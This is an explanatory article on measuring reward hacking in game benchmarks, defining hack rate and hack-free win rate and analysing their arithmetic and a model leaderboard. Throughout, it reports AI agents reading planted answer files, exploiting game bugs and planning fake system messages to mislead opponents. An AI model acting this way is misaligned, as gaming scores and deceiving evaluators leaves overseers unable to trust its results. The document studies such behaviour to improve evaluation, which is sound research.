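# Hack rate and hack-free win rate in game benchmarks for reward hacking

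## What counts as a hack and a win in a game benchmark

Hack rate and hack-free win rate measure how an AI agent behaves when it can win a game either by playing it or by exploiting a flaw in the software around it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play Wordle, a puzzle in which a player has six tries to guess a secret five-letter word and learns after each try which letters are right. They also gave the models commands for browsing a small file system, where they hid a file containing the secret word. An agent can work out the word from the feedback on its guesses, or it can open the file and copy the answer. The scorer records a win either way, because it checks only whether the guess matches the secret word.

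In one transcript, from a hard version of the puzzle with two guesses instead of six, the model began by reading the game's source code and found a bug that pads any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. The model called this a "cheat mechanism" and planned to use it. It then kept looking through the folders, found answer.txt, printed it, and guessed "agate". The search used no guesses, because file commands do not count as turns. The standard Wordle prompt gives the rules of the puzzle and lists the file commands without marking any files as off limits.

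Reward hacking is meeting a task's formal measure of success in a way that violates its intent. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. A model under test earns no such reward, but according to a footnote in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI evaluation group METR, its behaviour in tests is evidence of a habit it learned in training. Some writers therefore use the term only for training, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes. Others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule. Game benchmarks use this wider sense, and a "hack" is one such exploit.

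The agent is a language model that acts by issuing commands, and the environment is everything those commands can access, which here means the game program and the file system. A game is one episode, which runs until the agent wins, loses or runs out of turns. A trajectory is one or more games in a row during which the agent remembers the earlier ones. A planted hack is a flaw or leaked file that the designers put in the environment so that they can detect its use.

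### Why researchers use games

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a public arena for matches between models in August 2025, argues that games offer a "clear, unambiguous signal of success" and get harder as the opponent gets better. Games also suit the study of hacks because their explicit rules leave little room for argument about what a fair win looks like. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a solution that puts a large disk on a smaller one doesn't count. Designers can also change a game's difficulty without changing the hack, for instance by cutting the number of Wordle guesses. Many games are already available, too. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) released a collection of at least 57 text games in *TextArena*, and Roth and colleagues built their benchmark on top of it.

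The drawback of a clear-cut win is that a hacked win looks exactly like an honest one. On some of its programming tasks, METR could spot hacks by looking for impossibly high scores. That method fails where the score stops at 1, as it does on many other METR tasks and in any game that an agent simply wins or loses. As an alternative, METR had another model read the transcripts. It tried both methods on one set of runs and found five hacks. Both methods caught two of them, the model alone caught another two, and the score check alone caught one.

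Planted hacks avoid this problem. The program that serves the files records every read of the planted file, so no judge has to interpret a transcript. In the sample code on Roth and colleagues' project page, the environment returns a warning flag on the move that triggers the hack. However, this method counts only planted hacks. Roth and colleagues assume that the original game has no flaws, and an agent that exploited an unplanned one would be counted as honest. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *CHEATBENCH* that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

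Games also leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult to judge. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, observes that real decisions rarely come with the perfect information of chess, so Google DeepMind has added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to its arena. Hidden information is easier to add to a game than the other conditions of most paid work, where no referee declares a winner and no rulebook lists the legal moves. An agent's conduct in games can also be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. Phan and colleagues found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 hacking in 2% of board games and in all of its business assignments.

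### Four ways a game can end

Sorting games by outcome and by the presence of a hack gives four cells. In Wordle they look like this:

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| No hack | The agent deduces the word from the coloured letters | The agent runs out of guesses |
| Hack | The agent reads the word in the file and enters it | The agent uses the padding bug, gains some letters and still runs out of guesses |

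The cell for lost games with a hack matters because a hack doesn't always lead to a win. Roth and colleagues found that models sometimes trigger a planted bug without seeing how to use it to win, and an agent that reads its opponent's secret instructions in a negotiation can still strike a bad deal. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, agents submitted work with a clear bypass of the checker in 132 of 1,300 attempts. The defences caught all 132, so every hack that the auditors identified in submitted work belongs in this cell.

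An ordinary win rate adds up the two "won" cells, so it mixes words the agent deduced with words it got by hacking. The hack-free win rate is the share of wins among the games in which the agent did not hack. The hack rate covers both hack cells, since a hack counts whether or not it led to a win. It is measured per trajectory, as the share of trajectories that contain at least one hack.

Hacks are counted per trajectory, while hack-free wins are counted per game. Suppose an agent plays three games in one trajectory, wins one fairly, loses one fairly, and opens the answer file in the last. The whole trajectory counts as hacked, but the two clean games still count toward the hack-free win rate, as one win out of two. Roth and colleagues chose the trajectory as the unit for hacks because agents often start hacking only after some experience with the game.

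Roth and colleagues named and defined hack rate and hack-free win rate in May 2026. Outside games, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also reports success alongside hacking, with a task success rate of 83.2% and an exploit rate of 6.5% for agents that use software tools. Roth and colleagues contributed a named win rate, defined on clean games alone, to appear beside the hack rate on a game leaderboard.

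### Why one rate is not enough

An agent with a hack rate near zero may have noticed the hack and chosen not to use it. Such restraint does occur, but it is sometimes only partial. In one Wordle transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that short guesses would leak letters, dropped the idea because it broke the rules, and in the same passage kept investigating where the program stored the secret word.

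The agent may also never have come across the hack. Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the Wordle answer file. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, hacked in all their trajectories when the prompt gave the file's location, and in none when they had to list the contents of their own home folder to see it. They may have lacked the skill to find the file, or they may have taken a prompt that pointed to it as permission to open it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the zero shouldn't be read as honesty.

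Weak models can also fail to reach the point where a hack becomes possible. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested pairs of models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in eight settings with exploitable scoring. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings. Phan and colleagues likewise found that older models discovered fewer of the planted clues. Those models also acted less often on the clues they did discover, so ability accounts for only part of their lower hack rates.

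An agent may also not hack because it doesn't need to. A player who usually gets the word within four guesses gains little from reading the answer file. Roth and colleagues report that hack rates rose with difficulty across most models and games, as one would expect if agents hack more when they have trouble winning without it.

The hack-free win rate helps narrow down why an agent rarely hacks, though it doesn't settle the question. If the agent loses most of the games it plays without hacking, lack of need is not a plausible explanation, which leaves restraint or failure to find the flaw. If it wins nearly all of those games, lack of need remains possible, and the sensible next step is to make the game harder.

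A high win rate is also ambiguous, because it may reflect skill or hacking. In an example from outside games, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. From the same runs, the estimate was about 11 hours when hacked attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

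METR also tried discarding the hacked attempts, which is the closest analogue to a hack-free win rate. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because the discarded attempts included all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement of the model's ability. A hack-free win rate carries the same risk when an agent hacks mainly in the hard games, because the remaining games are then the easy ones.

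### Disagreement over what counts as a hack

Both rates depend on which acts count as hacks, and researchers disagree on this. Phan and colleagues call an act cheating only if it breaks a clear expectation of honest work, so an agent that merely comes across a clue has not cheated. Roth and colleagues count any use of a planted flaw, so opening the Wordle answer file is enough, even if the agent never enters the word.

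Definitions also differ on whether a hack has to succeed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define a hack as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly. In one of their settings, a model can log invalid sales to reach a quota, and it counts as having hacked only if it reaches the quota. Under that definition, no lost game can count as hacked. METR, by contrast, counted the attempt when agents in a programming task wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, though it conceded that it was not clear whether this was really cheating.

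A broad count of hacks can include innocent actions. The same edit to a saved chess position is legitimate when a programmer makes it to test an engine but cheating when a player makes it in a tournament. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak agent may trigger a bug by accident. In defence of a broad count, they cite transcripts in which models describe their own plans as cheating, and they point out that a model that has hacked once almost always hacks again. However, transcripts don't show intent in every case. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) examined 681 runs on machine-learning tasks, all of which two AI judges had both labelled as reward hacking. In 59% of the runs, the agent's own writing either identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. For the rest, there is weaker evidence that the agent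 knew it was cheating.

Government evaluators have mostly defined cheating without reference to the model's motive. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as taking shortcuts that are out of scope or against the rules, which does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in November 2025 that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. It also argued that a loophole in a test is unfair because it penalises models that stick to the intended task.

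NIST's standard seems right for the hack-free win rate, because copying a word from a file doesn't show skill at Wordle, even if the agent does it innocently. But if readers use the hack rate to judge how far they can trust an agent, the narrower standard of Phan and colleagues is a better fit, because an agent could honestly misread a prompt that gives it access to a file system and sets no limits on its use. Roth and colleagues use the same flag for both rates, so their hack rate probably includes some acts that Phan and colleagues would excuse.

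## The arithmetic of the two rates

The hack rate and hack-free win rate can mislead even when hacks are flagged without error, mostly because an agent's choice of when to hack also determines which games count toward the hack-free win rate.

### The formal definitions

Roth and colleagues start from two yes-or-no variables for each game. For the game in position n of a trajectory, Hₙ is 1 if the agent triggered at least one planted hack at any step, and 0 if it triggered none. Wₙ is 1 if the agent won and 0 if it didn't. The trajectory as a whole, τ (the Greek letter tau), has its own flag H(τ), which is 1 if the Hₙ of its games add up to at least 1. The hack rate is the expected value of the flag:

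hack rate = E[H(τ)]

The E stands for an average over all the trajectories a given agent would produce in a given environment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can hack in one run but not the next, and researchers have to estimate the average from a sample. For their leaderboard, Roth and colleagues ran each model through five trajectories of three games in each environment, so a model's hack rate in a single environment can only be a multiple of 20%.

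The hack-free win rate is an average of wins under a condition. For trajectories of three games it is:

hack-free win rate = (E[W₁ | H₁ = 0] + E[W₂ | H₂ = 0] + E[W₃ | H₃ = 0]) / 3

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the share of wins among the first games of all trajectories, excluding games in which the agent hacked. The second and third terms are the same shares for the second and third games, and the hack-free win rate is the unweighted average of the three. With N games per trajectory, it is the average of N terms.

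### How the rates fit together

It is easier to see how the rates are related if one ignores positions for the moment and puts all the games in one pool. Let q be the hacked share of games, meaning the share of single games in which the agent hacked. Let v be the hacked win rate, the share of those games that it won, and let w be the hack-free win rate. Every win comes either from a game with a hack or from a game without one, so:

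overall win rate = qv + (1 − q)w

The second term is the clean win share, c, which is the number of games won without a hack divided by the number of all games:

c = (1 − q)w

The hack-free win rate and the clean win share both count fair wins, but the first divides them by the number of games without hacks and the second by the number of all games. An agent that hacks 20 of 100 games and fairly wins 40 of the other 80 has a hack-free win rate of 50% and a clean win share of 40%.

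Neither number is quite what most readers want, which is the agent's honest ability, a: the win rate it would have over all the games if no hack were available. To write this down, one needs a quantity that the results don't contain. Let h be the win rate the agent would have had, without the hack, on the games it hacked. Then:

a = (1 − q)w + qh

Subtracting this from w gives the error that a reader makes by taking the hack-free win rate for honest ability:

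w − a = w − (1 − q)w − qh = q(w − h)

The error is zero if the agent never hacks, or if the games it hacks are as hard for it as the others. If it hacks mainly when it would otherwise lose, h is lower than w, and the hack-free win rate overstates its ability. This selection effect grows with the share of games hacked and with the gap in difficulty. In text games, models usually hack more as the games get harder, which pushes the error upwards.

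In a hypothetical benchmark, half the games are easy and half are hard. An agent playing fairly wins 90% of the easy games and 10% of the hard ones, so its honest ability is 50%. The table compares four agents with this same skill that differ only in when they hack. A hack is assumed always to win the game.

| Habit | q | w | c | Overall win rate | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hacks | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
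| Hacks half of the hard games | 25% | 63.3% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Hacks every hard game | 50% | 90% | 45% | 95% | 50% |
| Hacks every easy game | 50% | 10% | 5% | 55% | 50% |

If a leaderboard ranked these agents by hack-free win rate alone, the agent that hacks every hard game would score almost twice as high as the agent that never hacks. The formula gives the whole difference as 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The agent that hacks every easy game would instead score too low. This pattern is less likely, but it could occur if the flaw were easiest to find there.

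The clean win share can underestimate ability but never overestimate it, because c = a − qh. Using it to measure ability means assuming that the agent would have lost every game it hacked. This assumption is nearly right for the agent that hacks every hard game, where c is 5 points too low, but badly wrong for the agent that hacks every easy game, where c is 45 points too low.

The selection effect also distorts comparisons of one agent with itself. Suppose a developer tells the agent that hacks every hard game to stop hacking, and it obeys. Its hack-free win rate drops from 90% to 50%, even though its skill hasn't changed, because the rate now includes the hard games. Its clean win share rises from 45% to 50%.

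The correct measure of how much a hack helps is v − h, not v − w. The agent that hacks every hard game wins 100% of its hacked games and 90% of its clean ones, a gap of 10 points, although the hack raised its win rate on the hard games from 10% to 100%. If the hack worked only 60% of the time, v would be 60% and the hack would seem to hurt, even though the agent would still win six times as many of those games as it would without it. To study how hacks affect winning, Roth and colleagues chart hack-free win rates beside win rates in trajectories with a hack, for three environments per type of hack. If the models hacked mainly in games that were going badly, the chart understates how much the hacks helped.

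### Bounds on honest ability

Since h is a win rate, it can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting those two extremes into the formula for a gives a range that needs no guess about difficulty:

c ≤ a ≤ c + q

If it had played honestly, the agent would have lost every game it hacked at the lower end of the range and won them all at the upper end. The range is 45% to 95% for the agent that hacks every hard game and 47.5% to 72.5% for the agent that hacks half of them. Its width is always q, so when an agent hacks a large share of its games, its honest ability is almost unknown, however well it did in the clean ones.

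Economists have used bounds of this form for decades. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived them for data in which researchers see an outcome for only part of a sample. His example came from a Minneapolis study in which interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20% (21 of 106), if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 59% (63 of 106), if all of them did.

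The missing men correspond to the hacked games, so their 40% share corresponds to q, and the 20% corresponds to c. The counterpart of the hack-free win rate is the share with a home among the men whom interviewers found, 21 out of 64, or 33%. That figure is right for the whole group only if the missing men fared like the others. There is good reason to doubt that, since a man with an address may be easier to find. The interviewers found only 14 of the 31 women in the study, so the range for women was wider, from 10% to 65%.

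More data of the same kind won't narrow such a range. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates the uncertainty that comes from a small sample from the uncertainty that would remain with a sample of unlimited size. Running a thousand more games makes the estimates of c and q more precise but gives no information about h. Manski also points out that the data alone can never refute the assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. In a game benchmark, w = c + qw and the overall win rate is c + qv, so both always lie inside the range. The benchmark's own results therefore can't contradict a reader who takes either of them for honest ability.

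Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If there is good reason to think that the hacked games were at least as hard for the agent as the clean ones, then h is no higher than w, and the upper limit falls from c + q to w:

c ≤ a ≤ w

For the agent that hacks half of the hard games, this narrows the range from 47.5–72.5% to 47.5–63.3%. Under this assumption, the hack-free win rate is an upper bound on honest ability and the clean win share is a lower bound. A leaderboard could publish both without collecting more data, because they come from the same counts.

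Sorting the games by difficulty can improve the estimate further. The agent that hacks half of the hard games plays the other half fairly and wins 10% of them. It wins 90% of the easy games it plays fairly. Since half of all games are easy and half are hard, weighting the two rates equally gives 50%, which is its honest ability. The method works if, within each level of difficulty, the games the agent hacks are no harder than the ones it plays fairly. It fails for the agent that hacks every hard game, because there are no fairly played hard games from which to estimate a win rate.

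Designers can set the difficulty of many games directly, but for other tasks they need a measure that hacks don't contaminate. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted solutions and tests in 89 programming tasks. They graded each task by the average time models took to solve it when the prompt forbade them to read the planted folder. Tasks that took up to five minutes counted as easy, tasks that took five to fifteen counted as medium, and tasks that no model solved counted as hard. Some models opened the folder despite the ban, so even this measure isn't completely free of contamination.

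### The assumption behind the bounds

The range from c to c + q makes no assumption about the hacked games, but it assumes that each clean game would have had the same result if no hack had existed. This may not be true. In the hard Wordle game in which the model found the padding bug, it also learned from the source code that the secret word was a common noun from a basic English list. An agent that read the code and guessed only common nouns, without using either planted hack, would have an unfair advantage in a game that counted as clean. An agent could also play worse than usual after a long, unsuccessful search for a flaw.

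A framework from medical statistics helps to state the assumption precisely. *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) introduced it for trials in which something happens to patients between the treatment and the measurement of the result. The framework sorts patients by what would happen to them under either treatment, instead of by what did happen under the one they received. For a game benchmark, one can imagine the agent playing every game twice, once with the hack available and once with it removed. This divides the games into those the agent would hack if it could and those it would play without a hack in either version.

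The bounds assume that removing the hack doesn't change the result of games in which the agent would never hack. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "exclusion". Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, rejects it when studying a drug's effect on the quality of life of patients who may die before it can be measured. He wants to estimate the effect on patients who would survive with or without the drug, and exclusion would set that effect to zero. Exclusion is more plausible in a game benchmark, because a file that the agent never opens has few ways to affect its play.

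Exclusion also makes it possible to recover h by experiment. If researchers run the same games with the hack removed, they measure a directly, and the formula for a can be turned round:

h = (a − c) / q

The benefit of the hack, on the games where the agent used it, follows from the two overall win rates:

v − h = (overall win rate with the hack available − a) / q

For the agent that hacks every hard game, this is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.5, or 90 percentage points, which matches the jump from 10% to 100%. The same experiment can check the assumption, because a measured value of a outside the range from c to c + q could only result from chance or a failure of exclusion.

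Principal stratification also explains the error in comparing two models' hack-free win rates on a leaderboard. In a hypothetical trial of Rubin's, 20% of patients survive with or without the drug, and the drug raises their average quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Another 40% survive only with the drug and score 600. A further 20% survive only without it and score 800, and the rest die in either case. Survivors who took the drug average 700 and those who did not average 750. The drug therefore appears to lower quality of life by 50 points, but this comparison is between different kinds of patients. Among the patients who would survive either way, the drug raises the score by 200.

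Two models that hack different games also play different games fairly, so their hack-free win rates may not be directly comparable. The agent that never hacks and the agent that hacks every hard game have hack-free win rates of 50% and 90%, but each wins 90% of the easy games, which both play fairly. This fairer comparison is easier to make in a benchmark than in a clinical trial, because a designer can give both models the same secret words and compare them on the games that neither hacked, while a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments. The result would apply only to those games, which would probably be the easier ones. It would also be somewhat noisy, because a model may hack a given game in one run but not in the next.

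### Why the published rates cannot be multiplied

All these formulas use q, the hacked share of games. The hack rate that Roth and colleagues publish is a share of trajectories, so it can't be substituted for q. If 60% of three-game trajectories contain a hack, each of those trajectories may contain one, two or three hacked games. The hacked share of games is therefore between 20% (60% divided by 3) and 60%.

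Where q falls within that range depends on how hacks cluster. If each game had the same chance of a hack, independently of the others, the chance of three clean games would be (1 − q)³. Setting this to 40% gives a q of about 26%. But hacks are not independent, since a model that has hacked once tends to keep hacking. Each hacked trajectory therefore contains more hacked games on average, so a hack rate of 60% points to a q above 26%. Suppose a model that starts hacking continues to the end of the trajectory, and is equally likely to start in the first, second or third game. A hacked trajectory then contains two hacked games on average, and q is 60% × 2/3 = 40%.

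On the leaderboard, GLM-5.1 had a hack rate of 60% and a hack-free win rate of 42.9% on games where a file exposed the opponent's instructions. Multiplying 40% by 42.9% gives a clean win share of 17%, which is correct only if the model hacked all three games in every hacked trajectory. If it hacked just one game in each, the clean win share would be 34%. Because q and h are both uncertain, the model's honest ability on these games could be anywhere from 17% to 77%. Reporting the hacked share of games would remove part of that uncertainty, and any benchmark that flags hacks game by game already has the data to compute it.

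The hack rate also depends on trajectory length. An agent with an independent 10% chance of hacking in each game has a hack rate of 10% in single-game trajectories, 27% in trajectories of three games and 65% in trajectories of ten. Hack rates from trajectories of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and game. This problem does not arise with one game per trajectory, because the hack rate then equals q. Roth and colleagues used single-game trajectories in their experiments on difficulty. In the terminal benchmark, the unit is one run of one task, so its hack rates can go directly into the formulas.

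The same difference in units affects the chart of hacked win rates. The chart gives the win rate in trajectories where the model triggered a hack, but these trajectories can include games that the model played fairly. The bars for hacked play may therefore mix v with some of w, which would make the two win rates look closer than they are.

### Averaging by position

The formal definition averages over positions, while the formulas above pool all the clean games. The two methods agree when the agent hacks equally often in every position. When it hacks more in later games, they can differ a good deal. Take ten trajectories of three games with these results:

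| Position | Clean games | Clean games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Second game | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Third game | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Averaging the win rates for the three game positions gives 66.7%, while pooling all the games gives 9 wins out of 17, or 52.9%. The results differ because the average gives the two remaining third games as much weight as all ten first games.

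An agent with memory may improve from one game to the next. If it does, pooling counts mostly its early, inexperienced play, because hacks remove the later games, whereas averaging by position gives the three stages equal weight. But the position average is noisier, since a single lucky win in the third position can move it by several points. Unlike the pooled rate, it also doesn't give the clean win share when multiplied by 1 − q. In this example q is 13 out of 30 and the clean win share is 9 out of 30, or 30%, but multiplying the position average by 1 − q gives 38%.

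The leaderboard's summary columns average each rate over the four types of hack, which have different numbers of environments. The product of two such averages generally does not equal the average of the products, so even a leaderboard that published q would need to publish c as well.

### When few clean games remain

If an agent hacks every game, its hack-free win rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That would apply to Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 in the Wordle runs whose prompt gave the location of the answer file, if each trajectory was a single game. With c at 0% and q at 100%, the bounds also allow honest ability to be anything from 0% to 100%.

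Averaging by position makes missing values more likely. If a model hacks in the third game of all five trajectories in an environment, the third term has no value, even if the first and second games were all clean. Missing values are most likely at late positions, because models often need a few games to discover a hack and then keep using it.

Filling such a gap with a zero would be a mistake, because it would rank an agent of unknown skill below one that plays badly. Rubin objects to the same shortcut for patients who have died, because it mixes facts with a value judgement about death. If the four groups in his trial were of equal size and every missing score became a zero, the drug's average effect on quality of life would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0. A blank entry is more accurate. Reports should also give the number of clean games beside every hack-free win rate, since a rate based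 on two games can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Knowledge from an earlier hack

Under the formal definition, a game is clean if the agent triggers no hack during that game. The agent remembers earlier games in the trajectory, but hacks in those games don't affect whether the current one is clean. In one transcript of a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file with its opponent's private instructions and learned that the opponent needed only 50 cents for the bus. It then proposed to keep $1.50. If the opponent had the same instructions in the next game, the model could make the same offer from memory without opening the file. No hack would be flagged, so a win would count towards its hack-free win rate.

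How much this matters depends on the game. The secret word from one round of Wordle is useless in the next if the word changes, and an agent that opens the answer file again triggers a new flag. Leaked instructions, or anything else that stays the same between games, matter more.

A stricter rule would count a game as clean only if the agent had not yet hacked in that trajectory. This removes knowledge carried over from earlier hacks, but it discards more games and leaves mostly early ones, which strengthens the selection effect. Clearing the agent's memory after each game would solve the problem completely, but it would also hide the hacks that agents discover only with experience.

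### Undetected hacks

So far, every flag has been correct. Suppose instead that an agent hacks 30 games out of 100 and the benchmark misses 10 of them. The agent wins 50% of the games it plays fairly and 95% of those it hacks. On average, it wins 35 of its 70 clean games and 9.5 of the 10 undetected hacked games, so the benchmark records 44.5 wins in 80 supposedly clean games. The missed hacks make the agent look more honest than it is, with a measured hacked share of 20% instead of 30%, and more skilful, with a measured hack-free win rate of 55.6% instead of 50%.

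In general, let u be the share of all games in which a hack goes undetected. Then:

measured hack-free win rate = ((1 − q)w + uv) / (1 − q + u)

The measured rate is too high whenever v is greater than w, which is likely if the hack reveals the answer. If the hack backfires so often that v is lower than w, the measured rate is too low.

Missing one hack in three is plausible, given that METR's score check missed two hacks out of five. Flags on planted hacks miss every unplanned one, so Roth and colleagues treat the hack rates in their terminal benchmark as lower limits on the true rates. Undetected hacks would usually raise a hack-free win rate calculated from the same data, so that rate would not be a lower limit.

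Undetected hacks distort the lower limit much more than the upper one. In the example, the correct range for honest ability is 35% to 65%, but the range computed from the faulty flags is 44.5% to 64.5%. The upper limit barely changes because a game won by hacking counts towards it whether or not the hack is detected. The lower limit rises by almost the full share of games with undetected hacks. If the agent would have lost every game it hacked, its honest ability would be 35%, which is 9.5 percentage points below the computed lower limit.

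False flags, which mark fair games as hacked, raise the hack rate. If the flagged games are typical of the other fair games, the hack-free win rate stays the same on average, though it is based on fewer games. But agents may be most likely to look through files, and so trigger false flags, when a game is going badly. Removing those games raises the hack-free win rate, just as it would if the hacks were real.

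## Text games with planted hacks

Roth and colleagues used their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, to rank twelve models on both rates and to test what makes models hack more or less often.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark puts a layer of software, called a wrapper, between the agent and the game. At each step the agent sends an action to the wrapper. The wrapper passes moves, such as a guess in Wordle, to the game and runs file commands in a mock file system, then returns the result to the agent. The file commands let the agent list folders and read, move, encrypt, or decrypt files. In two-player games the agent can also write to files.

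Every action passes through the wrapper, so the wrapper can check each one against a list of planted hacks. Each hack is a function h(obs, a) of the agent's latest observation and its action, which equals 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 if it doesn't. The wrapper doesn't change the game's scoring. In games with a planted bug, agents can read the game's source code but not the code that detects hacks.

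The researchers chose four hacks meant to work in many different games. One is a hidden solution, a file that contains the answer. In Mastermind, where the player works out a secret sequence of colours from feedback on each guess, the file gives the sequence. Thirteen single-player games have such a file.

A logical bug is an error in the game's code. Each bug has to suit its game, and only five games have one. In Tower of Hanoi, the designers loosened the check that stops a player from putting a large disk on a smaller one, so a player can finish in far fewer moves. OpenAI's o3 noticed the error and wrote that it could "cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily".

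The other two hacks are for eight two-player games against another language model. One is to read the opponent's prompt (the instructions it received at the start) from a file that holds both players' prompts. In Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and tries to get the other to say it. An agent that opens the file learns which word to avoid.

The last hack is editing the opponent's prompt. Whatever the agent writes in a certain file appears in the opponent's view of the game on every turn. In Simple Negotiation, a trading game, GLM-5 planned to write a fake system message in this file to mislead the opponent about which resources were valuable.

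### The leaderboard

The leaderboard covers 21 games, 13 for one player and eight for two. An environment is one game with one type of hack, and each model played five trajectories of three games in each environment. Several single-player games used their harder versions. The answer files were one folder below the agent's home folder. The table gives each model's average over the four types of hack. Rank 1 is the lowest hack rate or the highest hack-free win rate.

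| Model | Hack rate | Rank | Hack-free win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 1 | 52.3% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 2 | 39.6% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 3 | 58.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.0% | 4 | 48.4% | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.8% | 5 | 48.3% | 11 |
| o3 | 16.0% | 6 | 56.0% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 7 | 55.3% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 8 | 55.8% | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 22.7% | 9 | 51.5% | 8 |
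| GPT-5 Codex | 23.3% | 10 | 52.6% | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 11 | 56.9% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 12 | 50.7% | 9 |

The models' rankings on hack rate and hack-free win rate are only weakly related. Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, has the second-lowest hack rate but the lowest hack-free win rate. GLM-5.1 has the second-highest hack-free win rate, but only Grok 4.1 Fast hacks more often. The rank correlation is about −0.2, so models that do well on one measure do slightly worse on the other, if anything.

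Roth and colleagues use the Pareto frontier to compare models on both rates without deciding how much each rate matters. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one. GPT-5.4 is on it because it has the lowest hack rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it has the highest hack-free win rate. GPT-5.4 beats Gemma on both rates, and Sonnet beats the other nine models on both. The choice between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet depends on whether Sonnet's six extra points of hack-free win rate matter more than its one extra point of hack rate.

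These results cover models from the spring of 2026 and earlier. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which Phan and colleagues tested in September, and the project page has no newer leaderboard. Roth and colleagues published a follow-up in August 2026, but it tested newer models on terminal tasks rather than the games.

### How firm the ranking is

The leaderboard gives percentages without counts, so the number of trajectories behind each one has to be inferred. At five trajectories per environment, the eleven environments with hidden solutions make 55 and the five with bugs make 25. The eight two-player games should make 40 for each type of hack, but the percentages don't fit that number. One hacked trajectory in 40 would be 2.5%, while the smallest rate above zero is 2.9%, or one in 35.

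The win rates are also consistent with 35 trajectories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hacks in the two-player games, and its hack-free win rates there, 45.7% and 47.6%, correspond to 48 and 50 wins in 105 games, or three games in each of 35 trajectories. The averages therefore seem to cover seven two-player games, although the list of environments has eight. Some models also appear to lack data for a single-player environment. For example, o3's 35% on logical bugs is impossible with 25 trajectories but would fit seven out of 20.

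| Type of hack | Inferred trajectories per model | Average hack rate | Average hack-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 55 | 12.7% | 61.1% |
| Logical bug | 25 | 34.8% | 55.8% |
| Reading the opponent's prompt | 35 | 17.5% | 46.0% |
| Editing the opponent's prompt | 35 | 3.8% | 45.5% |

With samples this small, a measured hack rate of 0% leaves room for a true rate well above zero. If an agent hacks with probability p in each trajectory, the chance of seeing no hacks in n trajectories is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

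p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 5% for 55 trajectories and 8% for 35. It holds for the average over the tested games, even if the agent hacks more in some than in others, but not for other games. Fifteen of the 48 hack rates behind the averages are zeros. GPT-5.4's 0% on hidden solutions is no real evidence that it is more honest there than Sonnet, which hacked in one of 55 trajectories.

The overall averages also weight the four types of hack equally, so logical bugs make up a quarter of each average but only a sixth of the trajectories. Models hack most often through logical bugs, which account for 83% of GPT-5.4's average hack rate, 95% of Sonnet's, and all of Gemma's and GPT-5.4 mini's. The order at the top of the table therefore depends mostly on 25 trajectories per model in five games.

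By the inferred counts, GPT-5.4 and Gemma each hacked in nine of 150 trajectories, and Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini each hacked in ten. One more trajectory with a bug hack would raise GPT-5.4's average to 9.4%. Gemma would then have the lowest hack rate and would join the Pareto frontier, even though it has the lowest hack-free win rate. With two more, GPT-5.4 would drop off the frontier, because Sonnet would beat it on both rates.

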